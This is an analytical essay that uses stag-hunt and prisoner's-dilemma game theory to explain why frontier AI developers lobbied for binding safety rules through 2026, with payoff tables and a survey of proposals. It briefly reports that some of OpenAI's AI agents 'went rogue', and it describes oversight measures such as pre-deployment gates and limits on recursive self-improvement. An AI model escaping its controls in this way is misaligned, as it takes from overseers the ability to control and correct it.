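# Industry lobbying for binding AI rules and the assurance game

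## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the role of an enforcer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some writers hold that each of them would rather slow down than race if its rivals slowed down too. Yet several of these companies have asked governments for rules that carry penalties. This is odd, because a firm with that preference should slow down without being forced once it knows the others will do the same.

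In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that episode and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. The question is hard because two arguments both seem right. A firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down, but rivals who share an interest in avoiding a disaster can also end up restraining each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, or assurance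 game, all the players would hold back if each could count on the rest.

### From Rousseau's hunters to two AI developers

The stag hunt takes its name from a few lines of the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early humans hunting deer together. Each man understood that the hunt would fail unless he kept his position. But if a hare came within reach, he went after it and gave little thought to the deer his companions had lost. Rousseau's hunter leaves because he never thinks about the future, not because he mistrusts the others.

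Later theorists kept the story of the hunt but changed the reason a hunter might leave his post, from shortsightedness to doubt about the others. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs: a share of the deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, and a man who waits for the deer alone gets 0. A hunter does best to stay at his post if he trusts the others to stay at theirs, and to take the hare if he expects them to leave. Skyrms also allows a variant in which a hare hunter does better when the others hunt deer, since he has the hares to himself. This variant suits companies, because a firm presumably gains more from racing when its rivals hold back than when they race too.

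Suppose there are two AI developers, A and B. Each chooses between restraint, which means slowing or gating development for safety, and racing, which means developing at full speed. Four payoffs describe how a developer values the possible results. They are usually labelled, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), R (reward) for joint restraint, T (temptation) for racing while the other restrains, P (punishment) for joint racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) for restraining while the other races. In both tables below, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and only T changes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

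Stag hunt (T = 3):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. To find one, we look for A's best reply to each choice B might make.

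In the stag hunt, if B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A restrains. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A races. The same holds for B, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. Both developers prefer joint restraint, which gives each of them 4 instead of 2, but once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0.

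In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two robbers in separate cells. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The developers face the same incentives. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore races in either case. Joint restraint is no longer stable, since either developer can move from 4 to 5 by breaking it, and the only equilibrium is joint racing at 2 each.

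The two games differ only in what a developer does when it is sure its rival will hold back. A developer that expects its rival to race will race in either game, so seeing two firms race is not enough to show which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer needs to know only its own payoffs to decide, while in the stag hunt it also needs a view about what the other developer will do. How confident that view has to be (the assurance threshold) depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

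Repeated play can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a firm that races today may lose its rival's restraint tomorrow. Skyrms traces this argument to Hobbes and Hume, and his method works on the dilemma above. In the repeated version, each round leads to another with probability 0.6, and each developer either always races or restrains until the other races and then races for good. Two developers with the conditional policy expect 10 each in total. A developer that always races against a conditional rival expects 8, from 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round. Against a rival that always races, the conditional policy yields 3 and constant racing yields 5. Each policy is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated dilemma a stag hunt. Skyrms points out that trust is still a problem. The argument also depends on there being many future rounds, which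 may not be true of AI development.

### Why AI development might be a stag hunt

The usual reason for treating frontier developers as players in a stag hunt is that a catastrophe would harm everyone, including the winner of the race. If racing brings a real chance of such a disaster, the payoff from racing alone (T) shrinks and may fall below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), even for a firm that cares only about profit.

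Fudenberg and Koh build a model on this idea. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes that threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. When it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

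*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) rests on a similar assumption, that a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Its model also partly supports the zero in the tables, because one lab's restraint achieves much less in it than a common rule does. A lab that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's accidents and also falls behind in the market.

Some writers take the same view of governments. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between states, Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, call the race a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt) because they argue that racing raises the danger of great-power conflict and loss of control.

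*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety that is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. A company gains speed by spending less on safety, and its rivals cut their own spending to keep up. In the only equilibrium, all of them have riskier systems and no better position in the race. The paper leaves open whether AI development will go this way.

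The models show that a shared catastrophe can produce a stag hunt, but none of these works measures any developer's payoffs to establish whether it has. The outcome also depends heavily on what each firm believes about the risk. Suppose one developer thinks disaster is likely, so its T is 3, while its rival thinks the danger is a fantasy, so its T is 5. The rival races whatever the other developer does. If the worried developer knows this, it compares 0 for restraint with 2 for racing, and races as well. Joint racing is then the only equilibrium, even though the worried developer wants restraint and would keep to it if its rival did.

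In a pure assurance game, every player has stag-hunt payoffs, everyone knows this and knows that the others know it, and nobody has any other motive, such as wanting to damage a competitor or look responsible in public. A developer is then uncertain only about what the others will do.

If one developer can move first and the other can see it, even that uncertainty disappears. Once B sees A restrain, B gets 4 from restraining and 3 from racing, so B restrains too. A can foresee this and has no reason to hesitate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the stag hunt with sequential moves as hardly a problem. Moving in sequence doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because after seeing A restrain, B gets 4 from restraining and 5 from racing, and so races.

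Frontier developers are some way from these easy conditions. There are more than two of them, and Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. Skyrms explains that when a project needs everyone, each extra participant is one more person to trust. Much of a developer's capability also stays inside the company until release. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that defects can build a longer lead before its rival can respond.

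### Reassurance, verification and enforcement

Reassurance is anything short of penalties that makes a player expect restraint from the others, such as promises, disclosure or inspection. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

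Verification is the part of reassurance that doesn't depend on anyone's word, because somebody checks what a developer is doing, for instance by inspecting its work or testing its unreleased models. This can matter a great deal in a stag hunt, since a promise of restraint is easy to make and a rival that relies on a false promise gets a payoff of 0.

Enforcement works on the payoffs. An enforcer is an outside authority that can punish racing, here usually a government.

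Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more willing to cooperate: greater confidence that the other company will cooperate, and four changes to the payoffs in the tables, namely a higher R, a higher S, a lower T or a lower P. Reassurance changes only the confidence. That is enough in the stag hunt, where a developer that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers the 4 from cooperating to the 3 from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same developer would still defect to get 5. Askell and colleagues therefore call the stag hunt the easier game to solve. Any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

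On their account, regulation can either remove the option of underinvesting in safety or penalize it through sanctions and fines. A government with the power to block training or release can prevent the two developers from racing, while a fine lowers the payoffs to racing and, if it is large enough, brings T below R in the prisoner's dilemma. Binding rules are legal duties backed by either penalties or a power to block. A voluntary commitment may use the same words as a statute, but a firm that breaks it keeps whatever it gained by racing, apart from any harm to its reputation.

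Two American industries suggest that an enforcer can help self-regulation work. The chemical industry has a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the nuclear institute as more successful. They think this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose serious sanctions. But chemical works and nuclear plants differ in many other ways, so the difference in success may have other causes.

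For a penalty to work, the enforcer has to be able to detect a breach, so enforcement needs verification as much as reassurance does. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't judge how risky an AI system is may be too strict or too lax. The enforcer also has to reach every player that matters. AI companies can move between countries fairly easily, so a national rule may lead governments to compete to host them. If a rule binds A but leaves B free to race, A restrains alone and gets a payoff of 0.

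Some binding laws enforce reassurance by requiring disclosure. A statute might require developers, under threat of a fine, to publish the results of their safety tests, but leave them free to train and release whatever they like. Whether the developers then restrain themselves still depends on which of the two games they are playing.

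## What frontier developers have asked governments for

OpenAI made the first well-known request in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the development and release of AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could take the licence away from a company that ignored them. Altman also wanted independent audits. In a blog post from the same period, he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that strict standards should apply only to systems more powerful than any technology yet created (The Decoder, *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

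Congress never set up the agency. Later requests instead began with disclosure requirements and, by the end of 2026, extended to a power to stop a company from training a model at all.

### From disclosure to a power to block

Anthropic at first asked for much less, supporting three state laws in 2025 and early 2026, SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that the company went no further then because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, he argues, whereas disclosure would at least produce evidence for a better law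 later.

By June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought there was enough evidence to call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before an aviation authority lets them fly.

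Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposal that accompanied the essay, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure computing). It would apply only to companies that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish a summary of the results, protect their systems against theft and hire at least one independent evaluator to review their work in public. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so a large developer could not treat them as a small fixed cost.

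The proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. But the blocking power covered only deployment, so a developer could still have trained increasingly capable models and used them in-house, which is a large part of racing. Anthropic also accepted that policymakers might begin with a lighter approach.

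OpenAI published its own federal blueprint the same month and asked for less. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models whether or not their developers agreed. The center could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI mentioned "meaningful accountability mechanisms" for companies that failed to meet their safety obligations, but did not make clear what would happen if a test found a model too dangerous to deploy. It also wanted the federal law to preempt, or displace, state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

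### September and October 2026

OpenAI took a firmer position on 9 September, after some of its AI agents had gone rogue. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer: "The prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments." He urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and said OpenAI would support state legislation until then. It backed four California bills, including some it had declined to endorse.

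OpenAI proposed a longer list of duties than it had in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists common tests, independent assessments, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice when a model gets round its security controls. It also lists alignment evaluations as a gate before deployment. This gate could keep a model off the market, which the June blueprint had ruled out, but it is unclear how much force it would have. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that OpenAI endorsed no federal bill and that Congress would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the evaluators' authority. The duties would fall on a small group of well-resourced labs and spare start-ups, small developers and researchers.

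Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. Its title resembles that of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by employees that the firms endorsed. The September essay was more a plan than a request for a law, and Amodei summarized its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of an employee. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second could take the form of a statute or a voluntary agreement.

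OpenAI addressed international coordination again on 21 September. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier models complement each other, with common measurements and incident-reporting rules.

A more concrete text appeared in October. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI and a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, claimed that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft (Common Dreams, 2026). He said it would have preempted certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. If he is right, the one federal bill Anthropic had promoted was weaker than the company's own June framework.

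### The statements of 30 November to 2 December

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, contains the most demanding request any developer has made of governments. It sets out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier.

A developer would have to assess risks when it started training a new frontier model, when it began using one internally, and before a release. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would run mandatory tests. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials could not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

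The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve its successors until a waiting period had passed, which the essay suggests should be 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the responsible authority could extend it. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Finally, the authorities could stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety standard for that level.

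Anthropic's June request would have let the government stop a product. The November principles would also let it stop the work that leads to the product, so they are the first of Anthropic's requests that would directly restrict racing in the sense used in the two games.

Amodei also argues that promises are not enough. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Stanton quotes his explanation that even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" (game theorists' term for breaking ranks) is enough to endanger the public. Amodei assumes here that Anthropic itself behaves well, so his warning is about the danger one careless firm poses to the public. We can't tell from it whether Anthropic would race if the others held back.

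Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, Amodei also says that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Some specialists think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, objects that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts the verification. He doesn't know how to write a risk-reporting duty that a reluctant company couldn't game, and says embedded evaluators have so far had less access than employees do.

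On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on that measure. The company also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

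That complaint closely resembles the problem of a player in a stag hunt. The remedy is also closer to reassurance than to enforcement, because the statement calls for shared industry standards and names no law, penalty or enforcer. OpenAI had asked for mandatory regulation in September, so it may have assumed the need for a law was already understood.

The other two statements were brief. Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen present the four statements as the leading companies begging to be stopped. That description fits Amodei's essay fairly well but fits the others less well, since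 only Amodei described a power that could stop anyone.

### The requests side by side

The time limits in the table include both deadlines for lawmakers and waiting periods for companies.

| Request | Whom it would bind | Penalty or blocking power | Verification | Time limit | Reach over foreign rivals | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Loss of licence | Tests and independent audits | None | International standards under US leadership | Danger from increasingly powerful models |
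| Anthropic, June 2026 | Companies above thresholds for computing and for revenue or research spending | Power to block deployment; fines tied to revenue | Published tests; independent evaluator | None | US law, with chip export controls as a separate request | The risks are now clear |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Unspecified accountability; no power to block | Mandatory federal evaluation | None | Keep the US advantage in computing | Early signs of self-improving AI |
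| OpenAI, 9 September 2026 | A few well-resourced labs | Evaluation gate before deployment; no fine named | Common tests, independent assessments, incident reports | Congress to act before it adjourns in December | Compatible international standards | AI is speeding up its own development |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Companies in democracies | None in the three steps | Embedded evaluators | None | Coordination with China; export controls | Safety has to keep up with capabilities |
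| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | Power to block release, training and internal use | Official or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days before a model may help to improve its successors | Export controls; no remote access to data centres from China | One defector can endanger the public |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026 | Every frontier lab, through shared standards | None named | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | None | No mechanism named | Superintelligence may escape human control; rivals' standards are unknown |
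| Hassabis, 30 November 2026 | Parties to a global pact | None named | None named | None | Global | Humans must always control AI |
| Suleyman, same week | Not specified | None named | None named | None | None named | No way forward without regulation |

None of the American proposals would bind a developer in China. OpenAI hopes that international standards will fill the gap, while Amodei asks the government to slow Chinese developers by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead, which would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. In the terms of the two games, he is trying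 to raise S, since an American developer would lose less by holding back alone, but its Chinese rival would be no more likely to hold back.

The reasons have also changed. Altman in 2023 and Anthropic in June 2026 based their case on the technology's dangers, as one might when arguing for drug or aircraft testing. Those arguments would hold even if the world had only one developer. OpenAI's June blueprint predicted that self-improving AI would increase competitive pressure, but the two companies did not both put the conduct of other labs near the centre of their case until November.

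### Companies and investors that did not ask

Meta and Nvidia are missing from VandeHei and Allen's list of companies that spoke out around 30 November. Absence from one list doesn't prove opposition, but Meta had resisted outside rules before. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. Nvidia, by contrast, mainly sells the chips that other companies train on, and the export controls Amodei wants would close a potential market to it.

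xAI falls somewhere in between. Elon Musk backed the direction of Amodei's September essay, but Common Dreams judges that xAI, like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, has proposed nothing as detailed as Amodei's second one.

Opposition has been clearer among investors. The Next Web reports that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in open models, fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. Brockman also funds it, with his own money. A power to block or reverse releases is harder on open models, which anyone can download and modify, than on other models. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers if a regulator orders it to, but nobody can recall copies that users already have.

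David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected to Amodei's plan on behalf of smaller developers. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, has taken a milder position. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, wants a single national standard because differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

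A company can stay out of a voluntary agreement it dislikes, as Meta did in Europe, but a statute would bind Meta whether or not it had asked for one. This is the practical difference behind Amodei's remark about universal compliance.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when OpenAI's deadline was about to expire. VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The only national agreement in that period was a voluntary White House accord, which the leading labs signed on 29 September.

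Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one of several bills under discussion, a bipartisan draft from June 2026. The bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the ban.

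A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws Anthropic had supported. According to a November summary by Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, however, the bill would let more protective state laws stand.

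Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than any developer. Their bill, introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Meanwhile the executive branch had found ways to hold models back without a new statute. In June President Trump signed an order creating a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was nominally voluntary, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that it works as compulsory licensing. Soon after the order, the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of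 American companies at the government's request. No standard existed, so nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. If this account is right, a developer that asks for a law may see the alternative as unpredictable official decisions rather than freedom from regulation. Amodei's insistence on a defined procedure would make sense for a company in that position.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

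## The inference from lobbying to prisoner's-dilemma incentives

In September 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that companies worried about the pace of development already control their own research schedules and release dates. Game theory makes the lobbying more puzzling, because a firm in a stag hunt that had good evidence of its rivals' restraint would have no obvious need for an outside enforcer.

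Many people conclude that the firms must be playing some other game. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a stag hunt, joint restraint sustains itself, because a firm that races while the others hold back ends up worse off.
2. An enforcer costs each firm something, such as paperwork, delay and the freedom to change its plans.
3. A firm doesn't ask for something costly that it doesn't need.
4. Several frontier developers have asked for an enforcer.
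5. So these developers either are not in a stag hunt, and presumably face prisoner's-dilemma incentives, or are in one and do not trust each other.

The weak point is the phrase "sustains itself". Joint racing also sustains itself in a stag hunt, so the opening premise applies only to firms that have already reached joint restraint, not to those still racing. The conclusion's clause about trust covers this gap, but popular versions of the argument tend to omit it.

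### Who thinks it is which game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the prisoner's-dilemma label in July 2026 to *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Axios reasoned that a joint slowdown might reduce the danger, but a lab or country that slowed down alone could lose out to its rivals in business, strategy and technology.

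Both parts of that reason hold in both games. In each table, joint restraint has a payoff of 4, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0, so a lab does better when all labs slow down than when all race, and worse when it slows down alone. The games differ in whether a lab that was sure its rivals had slowed down would then speed up, and the petition doesn't show which is true. The Decoder paraphrases the petition's key sentence as saying that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own.

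The same gap appears in an article on Lawfare, a website about law and security. The article quotes Anthropic's explanation for dropping a safety guarantee, which was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This describes how a firm responds to rivals that are racing, and racing is the best response to them in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

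Lawfare and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* both call the situation a collective action problem. The UChicago article reports on a model by Dziuda and a co-author in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter the market, even though all of them may prefer a slower race. But "collective action problem" is a broader term than "prisoner's dilemma". An older definition required that each player do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues deliberately weaken this, so that each player need only do better by not cooperating "given what we expect others will do". Their definition therefore also covers a stag hunt in which everyone expects the others not to cooperate.

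An earlier request for regulation, Microsoft's 2018 call for rules on facial recognition, came with a reason closer to a true prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might prefer to build systems that nobody can misuse but find that safeguards cost more than they bring in, unless the law or the threat of liability makes them worthwhile. A company in that position might skip the safeguards even if its competitors paid for theirs.

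VandeHei and Allen come closer to the other branch of the conclusion, writing in December that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are building in an unregulated race. But this mixes two fears, since a developer can doubt its own ability to control a powerful system without having any view about its rivals.

Researchers also disagree about which game applies. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon calls the race a prisoner's dilemma in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, then rejects that case, arguing that racing is not even in the racer's own interest.

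Katzke and Futerman defend the stag hunt in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states rather than firms. Two states that cooperate get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. According to the text, a state prefers to cooperate if it expects cooperation and to race if it expects racing. (The printed table doesn't quite fit this. If the row player's payoff comes first, as usual, a state facing a racer gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by racing, so it should always cooperate. Swapping the two mixed cells gives the game that the text describes.)

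They also show how such a state could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It therefore builds. An American official in this position would talk about the danger of slowing down alone, the same danger described in the petition, even if the United States would gladly stop once it was sure that China had.

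A blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the type of game from the chance of disaster. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone loses control of its AI with probability p, and its payoff is −D if it loses control and W if it doesn't. Building alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, which is less than the 0 from joint restraint when p is greater than W/(W + D).

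If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good (W = 1 and D = 9), the boundary is 10%. When p is 5%, racing alone is worth 0.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, it is worth −1 and the game is a stag hunt. The post reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Those estimates would place the game at the boundary or on the stag-hunt side of it.

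That result depends on the assumed nine-to-one ratio. One reader replied that fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For someone who sees it that way, victory might be as good as disaster is bad, and the boundary would rise to 50%. A request for regulation doesn't show what ratio or probability a chief executive has in mind.

The post also gives a careful version of the opening premise, which is that a treaty in a stag hunt doesn't strictly need enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. It describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

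### What an enforcer is worth to a firm

Suppose a government fines a firm an amount f whenever it races, and the scheme costs each firm k whatever it does. The payoffs become:

| The firm's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R − k | S − k |
| Race | T − f − k | P − f − k |

Since k is subtracted from every payoff, it doesn't affect the firm's choice between restraint and racing. It affects only whether the firm wants the enforcer.

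In a stag hunt where both firms already restrain themselves, each gets 4 without the enforcer and 4 − k with it, so the enforcer is worth −k to each. The inference assumes this case and is right about it, since these firms would give up k and gain nothing in return.

Now suppose that both firms are racing and that the fine is large enough to bring about joint restraint. Each firm's payoff goes from 2 to 4 − k, so the enforcer is worth R − P − k = 2 − k to each firm. If k is 0.5, each gains 1.5. The two tables differ only in T, which doesn't appear in this formula, so a firm stuck in joint racing has the same reason to ask for an enforcer in either game.

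Askell and colleagues call the extra value that cooperation would create the cooperation surplus (here R − P, or 2 for each firm). They argue that companies should be willing to invest in cooperative mechanisms to the extent that doing so makes them more likely to capture this surplus. Paying k for an enforcer is one such investment.

The developers had not settled into joint restraint when they made their requests. TechRadar pointed out in September that no company backing Amodei's plan had named a forthcoming model that it would delay. The case in which the enforcer is worth −k therefore did not apply to them, and their wish for an enforcer does not by itself show whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

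A sincere request for an enforcer does rule out a deadlock, a game in which both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game, with single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. In that game, an enforcer that secured restraint would be worth 1 − 2 − k to each player, which is a loss even if k is zero. A developer that sincerely asks for an enforcer must therefore think that joint restraint beats joint racing by more than k. Because deadlock is also possible, a game that isn't a stag hunt isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma.

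The inference also assumes that firms in a stag hunt could arrange restraint among themselves, but competition law may forbid it. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even firms that trusted each other completely would have to ask for that support.

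But antitrust law explains only part of what the developers want. A firm that needs permission to talk to its competitors can ask for an exemption, which involves no fines and no power to block a model. In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. An antitrust exemption wouldn't impose that requirement.

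People who reject the usual picture of the AI race also see a role for government. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not well described as an arms race, listed ways to escape such traps. Companies and countries can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them, and people can lobby governments to regulate.

### The remedy as a test

The games differ more clearly in what would solve them. These calculations omit k because it doesn't affect the firms' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival restrains, a firm gets 4 by restraining and 5 − f by racing, so it prefers restraint only if f is greater than T − R = 1. If the rival races, the firm gets 0 by restraining and 2 − f by racing, so it prefers restraint only if f is greater than P − S = 2.

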